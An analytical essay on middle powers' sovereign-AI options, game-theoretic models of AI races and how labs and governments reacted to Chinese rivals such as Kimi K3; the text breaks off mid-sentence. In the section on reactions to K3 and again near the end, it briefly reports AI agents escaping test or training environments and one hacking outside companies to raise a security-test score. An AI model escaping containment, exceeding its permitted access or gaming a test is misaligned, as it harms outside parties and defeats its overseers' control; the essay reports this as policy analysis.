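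In September 2023 Falcon 180B, from a state research institute in Abu Dhabi, led Hugging Face's ranking of open pretrained models, but models from Meta, Mistral and then Chinese developers soon passed it. The Emirates have since put more effort into hosting American data centres, including one for OpenAI. Hosting brings in money and perhaps some influence in Washington, but it doesn't give the Emirates control over the models that run in those data centres.

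India has focused instead on Indian languages and speech, where foreign developers have been weaker. Its government lent the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100 chips to train models for them. These models are far behind on general ability, but a farmer who asks a question aloud in Odia may not need a model that excels at mathematics. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the Indian and Emirati cases that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries, but that they needn't depend entirely on the United States or China. Japan has similar reasons to concentrate on robots, since its manufacturers already have the machines and the customers.

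### Pooling resources

No middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but together they could keep some technological independence, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Abecassis and colleagues offer the fullest plan for this, in which such countries would share computing power, the expensive pretraining stage, specialised data and the work of cleaning it. The partnership would bet on research directions that don't require matching the leaders' scale. It would also sell its AI on reliability, because banks, hospitals and other cautious customers want AI they can control and trust.

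By one count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A well-funded project could draw some of them home. But the figure includes people who left long ago for American companies and would have to give up their pay, colleagues and access to chips to return. Citation counts also reflect only published work, while much of what a frontier developer needs to know is unpublished.

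In the interview with Reed, Anton Leicht puts the cost of a joint project by allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of the combined output of the G7 countries other than the United States. If the full $500 billion went into construction at $38 billion per gigawatt, it would buy about 13 gigawatts of data centres, at least twice what OpenAI may have by the end of 2026. That much money would fund a real competitor, which none of the national budgets above would do, although the top American technology companies together invest far more each year.

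Abecassis and colleagues cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Both show that European governments can share the cost of a large technical project for decades. CERN publishes its results, so its members have little reason to fight over who gets them. But a frontier model has military and commercial uses, and its owners would have to agree on who may use it, who may modify it and what happens when one member wants to attack a target that another wants to protect. Airbus, unlike CERN, had a product to sell. Its first airliner entered service in 1974, but it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. An airliner can stay on sale for decades, whereas a language model is out of date within a year, so a partnership that argued for eighteen months over where to put the data centre would miss several generations of models.

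Washington could also stop the project by blocking its purchases of American chips, or split it by offering one important member guaranteed access to American models in exchange for leaving. A joint project is most attractive to countries that expect no such offer. The project would probably have to begin with a small group that commits money in advance, with others joining later on fixed terms.

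### Which strategy suits which future

A government needs some view of where AI is going to judge whether such a project is worth the money. Winter-Levy and colleagues build their scenarios from two unknowns: how fast the frontier will advance and how far the best systems will be ahead of cheap ones (the frontier premium).

| | Large premium | Small premium |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
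| Slower progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, one company or a small group has systems that nobody else can copy. The leaders have learned to block distillation, the American lead in chips holds, and the US government reserves the best models for itself and a few partners. If the best models are only slightly better than the rest, almost everyone has access to good AI, and countries differ mainly in how well they use it. Slower progress gives countries more time to adapt or negotiate.

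As of December 2026, progress is clearly fast, but the premium on the best models depends on the task. Open models are close to the best in routine coding but far behind in most scientific work. A country might therefore be in Transform or Die for its software industry and in Chokepoint World for its laboratories.

**Building at the frontier** makes most sense in Chokepoint World, the scenario in which nobody will sell the best models at any price. Bae argues that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could become far wider than it is now. Leicht doubts that a country without access would still be sovereign, since it would have little to bargain with if a stronger power wanted its land or a military base. But catching up is also hardest in this scenario, because distillation no longer works and the leaders are pulling away. A budget like Korea's would buy a model that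 is useful in the other scenarios but too weak in this one. Only a project on the scale Leicht describes has much chance, and it would have to start before anyone knew whether it was necessary.

A fallback model is a more modest aim. It only has to keep ministries, hospitals and power companies working if a foreign supplier disappears. Building one also means the country keeps a team that knows how to train models. Korea's planned cybersecurity model is a fallback of this kind. But a government can download and store a Chinese or American open-weight model for free, and in June the older closed models stayed available. A national fallback is worth paying for mainly where the government can't trust foreign weights or where they serve its language badly. It also needs regular users, or nobody will discover its faults until an emergency. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University,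 told 김 that the Korean state should be the first customer of Korean AI companies, buying their services instead of building its own chatbots.

Other countries already supply something the AI leaders need. The Netherlands has ASML, and Korea has its memory-chip makers. These positions in the supply chain are probably the strongest source of leverage that any of these countries has. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends specialising in part of the AI supply chain as one of four approaches, and Winter-Levy and colleagues think controlling a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht suggests also looking further downstream, at sectors that stand between progress in AI and its effects on the economy.

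A memory embargo would still be awkward for Korea to use. Washington can switch off a model in an evening, but an embargo would mainly affect next year's chips. Korean companies would also lose their best customers, and Korea relies on American troops for its defence. The order of June 12 applied to Koreans and the Dutch like everyone else. A chokepoint is more useful for negotiating guarantees beforehand than for retaliating afterwards, and few countries could create a new one quickly. Taiwan invested in chipmaking in the early 1980s and took decades to reach its present importance.

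Buying access gets a country the best models immediately, for a small fraction of the cost of developing them. Leicht also makes the case for this in *Import Imperatives*, and has worked on proposals for an American programme to export AI to allies. The research organisation Forethought suggests a bargain in which middle powers help the United States stay ahead of China and receive continued access to frontier AI in return. It admits that enforcing the American side is the hard part. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the order bound Anthropic. A treaty or contracts with several suppliers would be better, but American law covers all the leading suppliers. The buyer's best protection may be a good open alternative, because Washington would then gain less from cutting the buyer off, though this protection is weakest in Chokepoint World.

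The last option is to worry less about who makes the models. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This is close to Ding's view that widespread use of a technology matters more than inventing it. This option works best when the premium is small, and the spending is useful even if the forecasts are wrong, since a hospital with well-organised records can change models more easily than one without. The drawbacks are that successful adopters have more to lose if their access is cut off, and much of the profit goes abroad.

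Korean consumers don't seem to mind relying on American AI. In October 2026, about 91% of the country's AI app users used ChatGPT. Claude's app had 2.1 million monthly users there, up from 140,000 a year earlier, even though the American government had switched off Claude's newest model during that year.

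## What formal race models say about an added competitor

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of AI races that help show when an extra rival matters and how much. In the best-known model, each extra team usually makes a disaster more likely. But that model assumes every team is equally likely to be the best, and most countries that now train their own AI models have almost no chance of being the best.

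### Why more teams take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

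A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much ability counts compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution gains one point. If μ is 10, that point is a tenth of the gap in ability between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ is 0.5, the point is twice that gap, so a reckless weak team can beat a careful strong one.

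Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to reality, since a team may know its budget but not how hard the problem is. All the teams are then in the same position, so they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. They settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. A tiny cut in safety, ε, must therefore do a team exactly as much good as harm:

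- The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Setting the two equal gives *se*/μ = 1/*n*. Since *s* can't exceed 1, the equilibrium is

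*s* = min(1, μ/(*ne*))

which matches the paper's result. The number of teams affects only the loss. With more rivals a team is less often near the top, but when it is, a rival is more likely to be just ahead, and the two effects cancel out. So the benefit of cutting corners stays the same. But a team in a crowded race seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the formula gives *s* = 2/*n*:

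| Teams | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 11 | 0.18 | 82% |

These percentages follow from the chosen values of μ and *e* and are not forecasts. The decline in added risk is more informative. The third team adds 33 percentage points of risk, and the eleventh adds only two.

### What the teams know about each other

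The results change if teams know more. In the private-information version of the model, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability *x* then chooses

*s* = min(1, *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1))

so strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble.

In the public-information version, everyone knows everything, and the leader's choice depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To win, the second team would have to set its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore holds back as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses

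*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

For *e* = 0.5, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

When μ is 1, five teams are more dangerous than two, whatever the teams know. With public information, this is because adding teams shrinks the best team's average lead over the next. With *n* teams, that lead is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five.

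The clear exception is private information with a high μ, where five teams are safer than two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With *e* = 0.5, five teams become safer once μ passes about 3.8. A smaller exception occurs when teams have no information. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives zero risk until an eleventh team joins, although they write that extra teams always increase the danger in this case.

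### Why only a close entrant adds pressure

All these results assume that every team draws its capability from the same range. This gives a newcomer the same chance as any other team of being the most capable, though a real latecomer's chance is usually lower.

Suppose two leaders have capabilities between 2 and 3, and an entrant's is between 0 and 1. The entrant scores at most 1 − 0 = 1, by taking no precautions, while a leader who takes full precautions still scores at least 2 − 1 = 1. The entrant can't beat either leader, so the leaders have no reason to change their precautions. If *e* is 0.5 and the leaders don't know their exact capabilities, both take full precautions and the risk is zero, just as before the entrant arrived. Putting *n* = 3 into the formula would wrongly give a risk of 33%.

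With public information, the model also shows how close is close enough. A leader with a lead of *e* or more takes full precautions, and only the team in second place affects its choice. For example, let *e* be 0.8, with the leader at 2.9 and its rival at 2.3:

| Entrant's capability | Lead of the best team | Its safety level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
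| 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 3.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 0% |

In the model, an entrant at 1.5 does not change the risk, while one that arrives just behind or just ahead of the leader triples it. An entrant far ahead removes the risk, because it can be careful without losing its lead. A bitter enemy can raise the risk from further behind than a friendly country can.

The model describes a single race in which capabilities never change. A country too far behind to matter today could be close in three years, and the leaders may act on that expectation.

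### What luck changes

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the weaker of two states some chance. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, the probability that state 1 wins is

e<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*mk*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

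where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. When *m* is near zero the result is almost a coin toss, and as *m* grows the model turns into the earlier one.

Luck seems to undermine the argument about distance. If a leader at 2.5 takes full precautions and an entrant at 0.5 takes none, the difference in *k* is 1. The entrant then wins 27% of the time if *m* is 1, 5% if *m* is 3 and almost never if *m* is 10.

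But when luck decides the race, cutting corners on safety also improves a state's odds less. If *m* is 1 or lower, the improvement is so small that full safety is each state's best choice whatever its rival does, even though the entrant might win.

In between, a distant entrant can be dangerous without putting pressure on the leader. If *m* is 2, enmity is at its maximum and both states know each other's capabilities, the entrant does best by choosing a safety level of about 0.52. At that level, the entrant wins about 4.5% of the time, which creates a 2% risk of disaster. The leader still takes full precautions, because the entrant is so unlikely to win that racing it isn't worthwhile.

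That calculation includes only the winner's mistakes. A losing state may also run dangerous tests, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes riskier the more the loser's precautions matter. Each state then controls less of the total danger, so it gains less from being careful. In one version of the model, with maximum enmity and both states' precautions counting equally, each state takes half as much care as it would if only the winner's precautions counted. The fact that a weak developer is far behind is therefore little reassurance if it can still cause a worldwide accident.

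Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. Publishing capabilities makes states race harder if they learn they are close, but relax if they learn they are far apart. In their main example, public information is safer than private information while *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. If a new entrant is weak, a leader that can see how far behind the entrant is has less reason to hurry.

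### Followers that give up

Competitors in the models described so far pay nothing to race, so none ever drops out. Patent-race models, in which the first inventor takes most of the reward, include the cost of research. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* when a firm that is behind will keep paying for research.

In the paper's starting example, a firm's chance of a discovery grows with its experience. One firm could profit alone, but two competing firms would both lose money. A firm with any head start, however small, then drives the other out immediately. The leader will be the first to have enough experience to make staying in worthwhile, and from then on it won't quit. The follower can foresee that it will have to leave at that point, so it leaves now to save money, even though its chance of making the discovery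 first is almost as good as the leader's.

The follower stays in the race only if it has some chance of getting ahead. In a two-stage race, a lucky breakthrough in the first stage can put the weaker firm in front, which is the patent-race version of a window of opportunity. A follower that can hide its progress may also catch up before the leader reacts.

Their model of secrecy gives precise predictions. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step cheaply or take two steps at more than double the cost, and it sees its rival's move only afterwards. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 15:

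- If the firms are level and near the finish, both take two steps every time.
- If the leader has three steps to go and the follower has four, both have to keep the other guessing. The follower gives up with a probability of 89%, and the leader hurries with a probability of 57%.
- If the follower is two or more steps behind, it gives up and the leader slows to the cheap pace.

If the firms could see each other's moves twice as often, the follower would compete only when it was within half a step.

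The result depends on research being expensive and on the follower wanting only the prize. A government may keep paying for a national model for other reasons, such as having a fallback or serving its own language. South Korea's frontier project, for instance, doesn't aim to match the American companies. Because such a programme's funding doesn't depend on winning, it can survive with no hope of leading, and the leader needn't speed up to stay ahead of it.

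### Followers that gamble

A follower can also respond to falling behind by taking a desperate risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn about a technology over time. At any point a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that is safer because the state understands it better.

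A laggard will gamble if it expects less harm from deploying now than from waiting. In a simplified example, suppose it rates the harm from a disaster at 1, from losing the race at 0.6 and from winning at 0, and it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys its best version now, it has a 39% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing anyway. The expected harm from deploying is 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.41, which is less than the 0.6 from waiting, so it deploys.

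A weaker laggard might have only a 4% chance of winning, with the same 11% risk of disaster. Its expected loss from gambling is 0.11 + 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.62, slightly more than the 0.6 from waiting, so it waits. The stronger laggard would also wait if its loss from being beaten were only 0.2, because its expected loss from gambling would then be 0.21.

Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard can make the race safer by catching up when enmity is high and its existing technology has a decent chance of working. This is because the laggard can then get the same power at less risk. In one of their examples, it can match the power of its old best version with a 1% risk of disaster instead of 11%. When these conditions don't hold, the laggard does nothing until it catches up, and catching up adds to the danger.

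This partly contradicts Armstrong and colleagues, who find that an even race is the most dangerous kind. In their model, capability is fixed and every precaution slows development, so close rivals cannot be both safe and competitive. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, waiting brings knowledge that makes the same level of capability safer. In both models, a state with little chance of winning holds back, but Stafford and colleagues also find danger when a state is behind but can still win.

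Their draft also models races with three states. One leader with two laggards is the safest arrangement when enmity is low or the laggards' technology is poor. When enmity is high and the laggards' technology is good, a three-way tie is safest. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. They still suspect that extra competitors generally raise the risk between two well-matched powers, since each has less hope of winning if it waits for a safe version.

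A leader could also bargain with a laggard to stay out. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the reward for leading is high, the pact works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Forethought proposes a similar bargain, in which middle powers would support the American lead in return for access to frontier AI.

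### Newer models

Much of the recent work models races without a finish line. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe two firms that choose every day how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

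If the danger is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, what the firms do depends on its size, λ:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, because the danger is too small to be worth slowing down for.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, they may race or they may both keep pace with safety. Each outcome sustains itself once the firms expect it.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.

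With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A danger of 0.9 falls between them, so the firms may or may not race permanently. If safety knowledge advanced faster, at *g* = 0.75, the boundaries would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the same danger would rule out permanent racing. A country that entered with safety research instead of a rival model might therefore reduce the pressure to race.

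The model has only two firms, but its assumptions suggest how a third would affect the race. The danger depends only on the most capable firm, so a newcomer well behind would add no danger. A newcomer near the front would also have to show restraint, or the other two would have less reason to keep doing so.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms see each other's progress only after a delay *L*, a firm that cheats can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds. When the danger is in the middle range, a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile. They suggest shortening the delay by placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside the companies. Every additional developer at the frontier would need the same scrutiny.

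*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, addresses the number of firms more directly. In its model, dividing an industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The important assumption is that the pool is fixed. A government's money is usually new to the industry, and some of it could pay for safety work. But top researchers, memory chips and power connections are scarce, so an entrant would take some of those from other developers.

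*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the incentive to race into impatience for profit, danger that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. Keeping a newcomer out would mainly affect the contest and would leave the existing developers as impatient for profit as before.

The gap between competitors matters again in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), where a frontrunner and a laggard each choose between racing and a moratorium. The laggard's chance of winning depends on the gap divided by the uncertainty about who will succeed. If the gap is twice the uncertainty (0.5 against 0.25), the laggard has a 12% chance when both pause. If it races while the frontrunner pauses, its chance rises to 20%, assuming the paper's standard loss of safety for a country that races. If the gap is eight times the uncertainty, racing raises the laggard's chance only from 0.03%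 to 0.06%, a gain that hardly justifies any danger to itself.

*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by Han and colleagues, uses an evolutionary model in which developers copy whichever developers are doing well rather than calculate the best strategy. When winning is quick and the risk is moderate, unsafe behaviour can spread even though everyone would be better off if all were careful. This happens because the faster developer takes the whole prize, although the payoffs that developers compare already include the chance that an unsafe one loses everything in a disaster.

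*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a related game by Domingos and Han from two companies to any number. In each round, a company chooses either a safe step, which moves it forward by 1 at a cost, or an unsafe step, which moves it forward by 1.5. The race stops after a number of rounds that the players don't know, and companies tied for first place share the prize. The winner may then suffer a setback, which is more likely if it took more unsafe steps.

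Because companies that all play safe split the prize, adding competitors in itself strengthens the incentive to cut safety. Each company gets half the prize if there are two and a fifth if there are five. A company that takes one unsafe step while the rest stay safe gets the whole prize, unless it has a setback. Ignoring the cost of safe steps, and assuming that a company with a setback loses all of the prize, the unsafe step has the higher expected payoff if the risk of a setback is below 50% with two companies or below 80% with five.

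This again applies only to companies that can win. Over ten rounds, a company that always takes unsafe steps gains 5 on one that always plays safe, so an entrant can overtake a careful leader if it starts 4 behind but not if it starts 6 behind.

Most of the other new models don't test the effect of a newcomer. For instance, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, though it acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also be in the race.

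### Objections to the models

A common objection is that AI has no single winner. Several companies sell good models at once, and the third best still earns money. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller penalty for losing means a lower *e*, and the risk is very sensitive to *e*. With five teams and μ = 1, reducing *e* from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the risk from 60% to zero. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms still race under some conditions without a final prize, so the objection weakens the case for alarm without removing it. The objection is weakest if the first developer to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead.

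Another objection is that safety work doesn't always slow developers down. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't delete their files, so some safety work also improves the product. If precautions slow teams down only half as much as the model assumes, five teams choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the risk falls from 60% to 20%. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, even for research that everyone shares. By this argument, a new competitor could do harm by speeding up progress, even if no developer skips a test.

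The models also assume that everyone agrees on the payoffs and the dangers, but developers disagree widely about how likely a disaster is. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic decides for everyone, a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named the "unilateralist's curse". If each developer independently has a 10% chance of badly underestimating a danger, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two developers and 41% with five. This calculation doesn't depend on anyone trying to win, so an extra developer can add risk without adding racing pressure, provided it is capable of building the dangerous system.

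Finally, how much a newcomer adds to the risk depends on who else counts as a player. Some of the models treat a state as one player, although American companies compete mainly with one another. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, if only the United States and China count, a newcomer is the third player and raises the risk from zero to 33%. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the only serious contenders, it is the fourth and raises the risk from 33% to 50%. If five Chinese companies are added to those three, it is the ninth and raises the risk from 75% to 78%. Governments can also change the number of players, for instance by merging their developers into one national project.

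## How leaders and governments respond when a follower draws near

The race models predict that a developer will reduce its precautions when a rival gets close. Chinese developers have twice come close enough to alarm the American leaders, with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both times, there was much more talk of racing than evidence that anyone cut corners. The clearest changes are in the companies' written safety policies, and competition among American companies probably explains them at least as well as competition from China does.

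### After DeepSeek-R1

On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", and LawAI, a legal research institute, described "something of a panic" in the United States.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and wrote, "we will pull up some releases." Companies rarely admit so openly to hurrying, yet it is hard to find a release that changed as a result. OpenAI released the o3-mini model four days later, but Altman had already said on January 17 that it was a couple of weeks away.

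The evidence on testing is better. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to evaluate its newest models, while some had six months with GPT-4. People who knew the process blamed the pressure to stay ahead. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. R1 may have added to the hurry but didn't start it. According to the Washington Post, OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week in May 2024. It launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, when few people in the industry worried about Chinese rivals.

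Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to DeepSeek's R1 model by calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China. He told ChinaTalk that the cost of AI had been falling for years and that newcomers to the subject had misunderstood R1's low cost. So he thought DeepSeek was roughly on trend, but he still wanted the government to slow it down. Holding a rival back is a competitive response, but it doesn't require any developer to test its models less.

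The Trump administration already favoured speed over safety rules before R1. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on January 20, the day R1 came out, which was too early to be a reaction. In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In April the administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and in July it reversed that decision.

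President Xi Jinping included DeepSeek's founder in a February meeting with leading entrepreneurs in Beijing. The Wall Street Journal reported soon afterwards that Chinese officials were telling AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. China took these steps to protect an asset, and they had little to do with safety.

### After Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier than R1 had, at least on some measures. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* quoted an analyst who expected K3 to set off a "code red" at some companies. It also described a dilemma for Washington, where strict safety rules could slow American developers just as China sped up, while loose ones could let dangerous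 capabilities out.

Much of the alarm was about money. K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, which threatened American companies' prices and the case for their huge data centres. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the heads of American AI companies wouldn't lobby against open-weight models unless they felt threatened. None of these reports describes a company shortening a safety test because of K3.

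The best-documented change in the following weeks was toward slowing down. On July 21, five days after Moonshot announced K3, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test. It paused its model training. By July 30, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. But the signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

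An accident thus slowed OpenAI more than a close rival sped it up, at least in public. Racing pressure should be weakest after an accident like this one, which was OpenAI's own and embarrassed it directly.

The US government mostly left safety to the companies. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" under which the companies would voluntarily strengthen their internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Around the same time, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a modest measure, but having a close rival evidently did not rule out cooperation.

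In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Taken literally, this condition would permit quite strict rules, because the United States is ahead and could lose some ground without falling far behind. But the closer China gets, the easier it is for opponents of a rule to argue that it doesn't meet the condition.

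### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI added its provision in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a dangerous model needs. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risk has changed, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

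Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause at the time, but the reasoning behind it has some merit. If anyone can already get dangerous help from an unprotected model, a strict filter on a second model prevents less harm. But one careless developer is enough to trigger the clause. If several companies had the same clause, each could relax until it was only slightly more careful than the least careful one. Every new frontier developer makes it more likely that one will be careless. In mid-2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

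Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a 2023 promise to "temporarily pause training" if its models became more powerful than its safety measures could handle (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The change is the best evidence of racing pressure in either company's policies, but Anthropic didn't single out China, and it made the change five months before K3.

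Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, was still the current one on Anthropic's website on December 2, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. An appendix lists what it promises in relation to competitors:

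| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' precautions, and delay until it does |
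| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and can't show that its model is safe | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row follows from the first two. Suppose Anthropic is well ahead and has promised to delay. If a follower gets close, the promise in the first row no longer applies. If that follower also can't demonstrate strong safeguards, the second row doesn't apply either, however careful every other developer is. A single new developer can therefore cancel both promises to delay. Uncertainty can cancel them too, because Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors before either promise applies.

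A "highly capable" model is roughly one that either could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or has doubled the pace of AI progress through its research and seems likely to speed it up further. METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, so the company appears close to meeting the second condition, and these promises may soon have practical effects.

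### Leaders that held back

Companies haven't always acted less cautiously after weakening their promises. In April 2026, two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, although a general release would have brought in more money. OpenAI then gave its cybersecurity model, Daybreak, a limited release too. Both companies could still charge partners for access and gain goodwill in Washington, but they lost customers by limiting the releases.

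On November 30 Amodei announced a longer list of delays. Anthropic had postponed the general release of new models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse, and had restricted its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the main step as a six-week delay in releasing a model, while *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had pushed back the training of its next generation by at least six weeks. Delaying a release mainly costs a company revenue, because it can keep improving the model in private, but delaying training uses up some of its lead.

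Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't regard six weeks as a disaster.

The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI argued that cautious companies need shared rules so they aren't left behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped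 from a training environment.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

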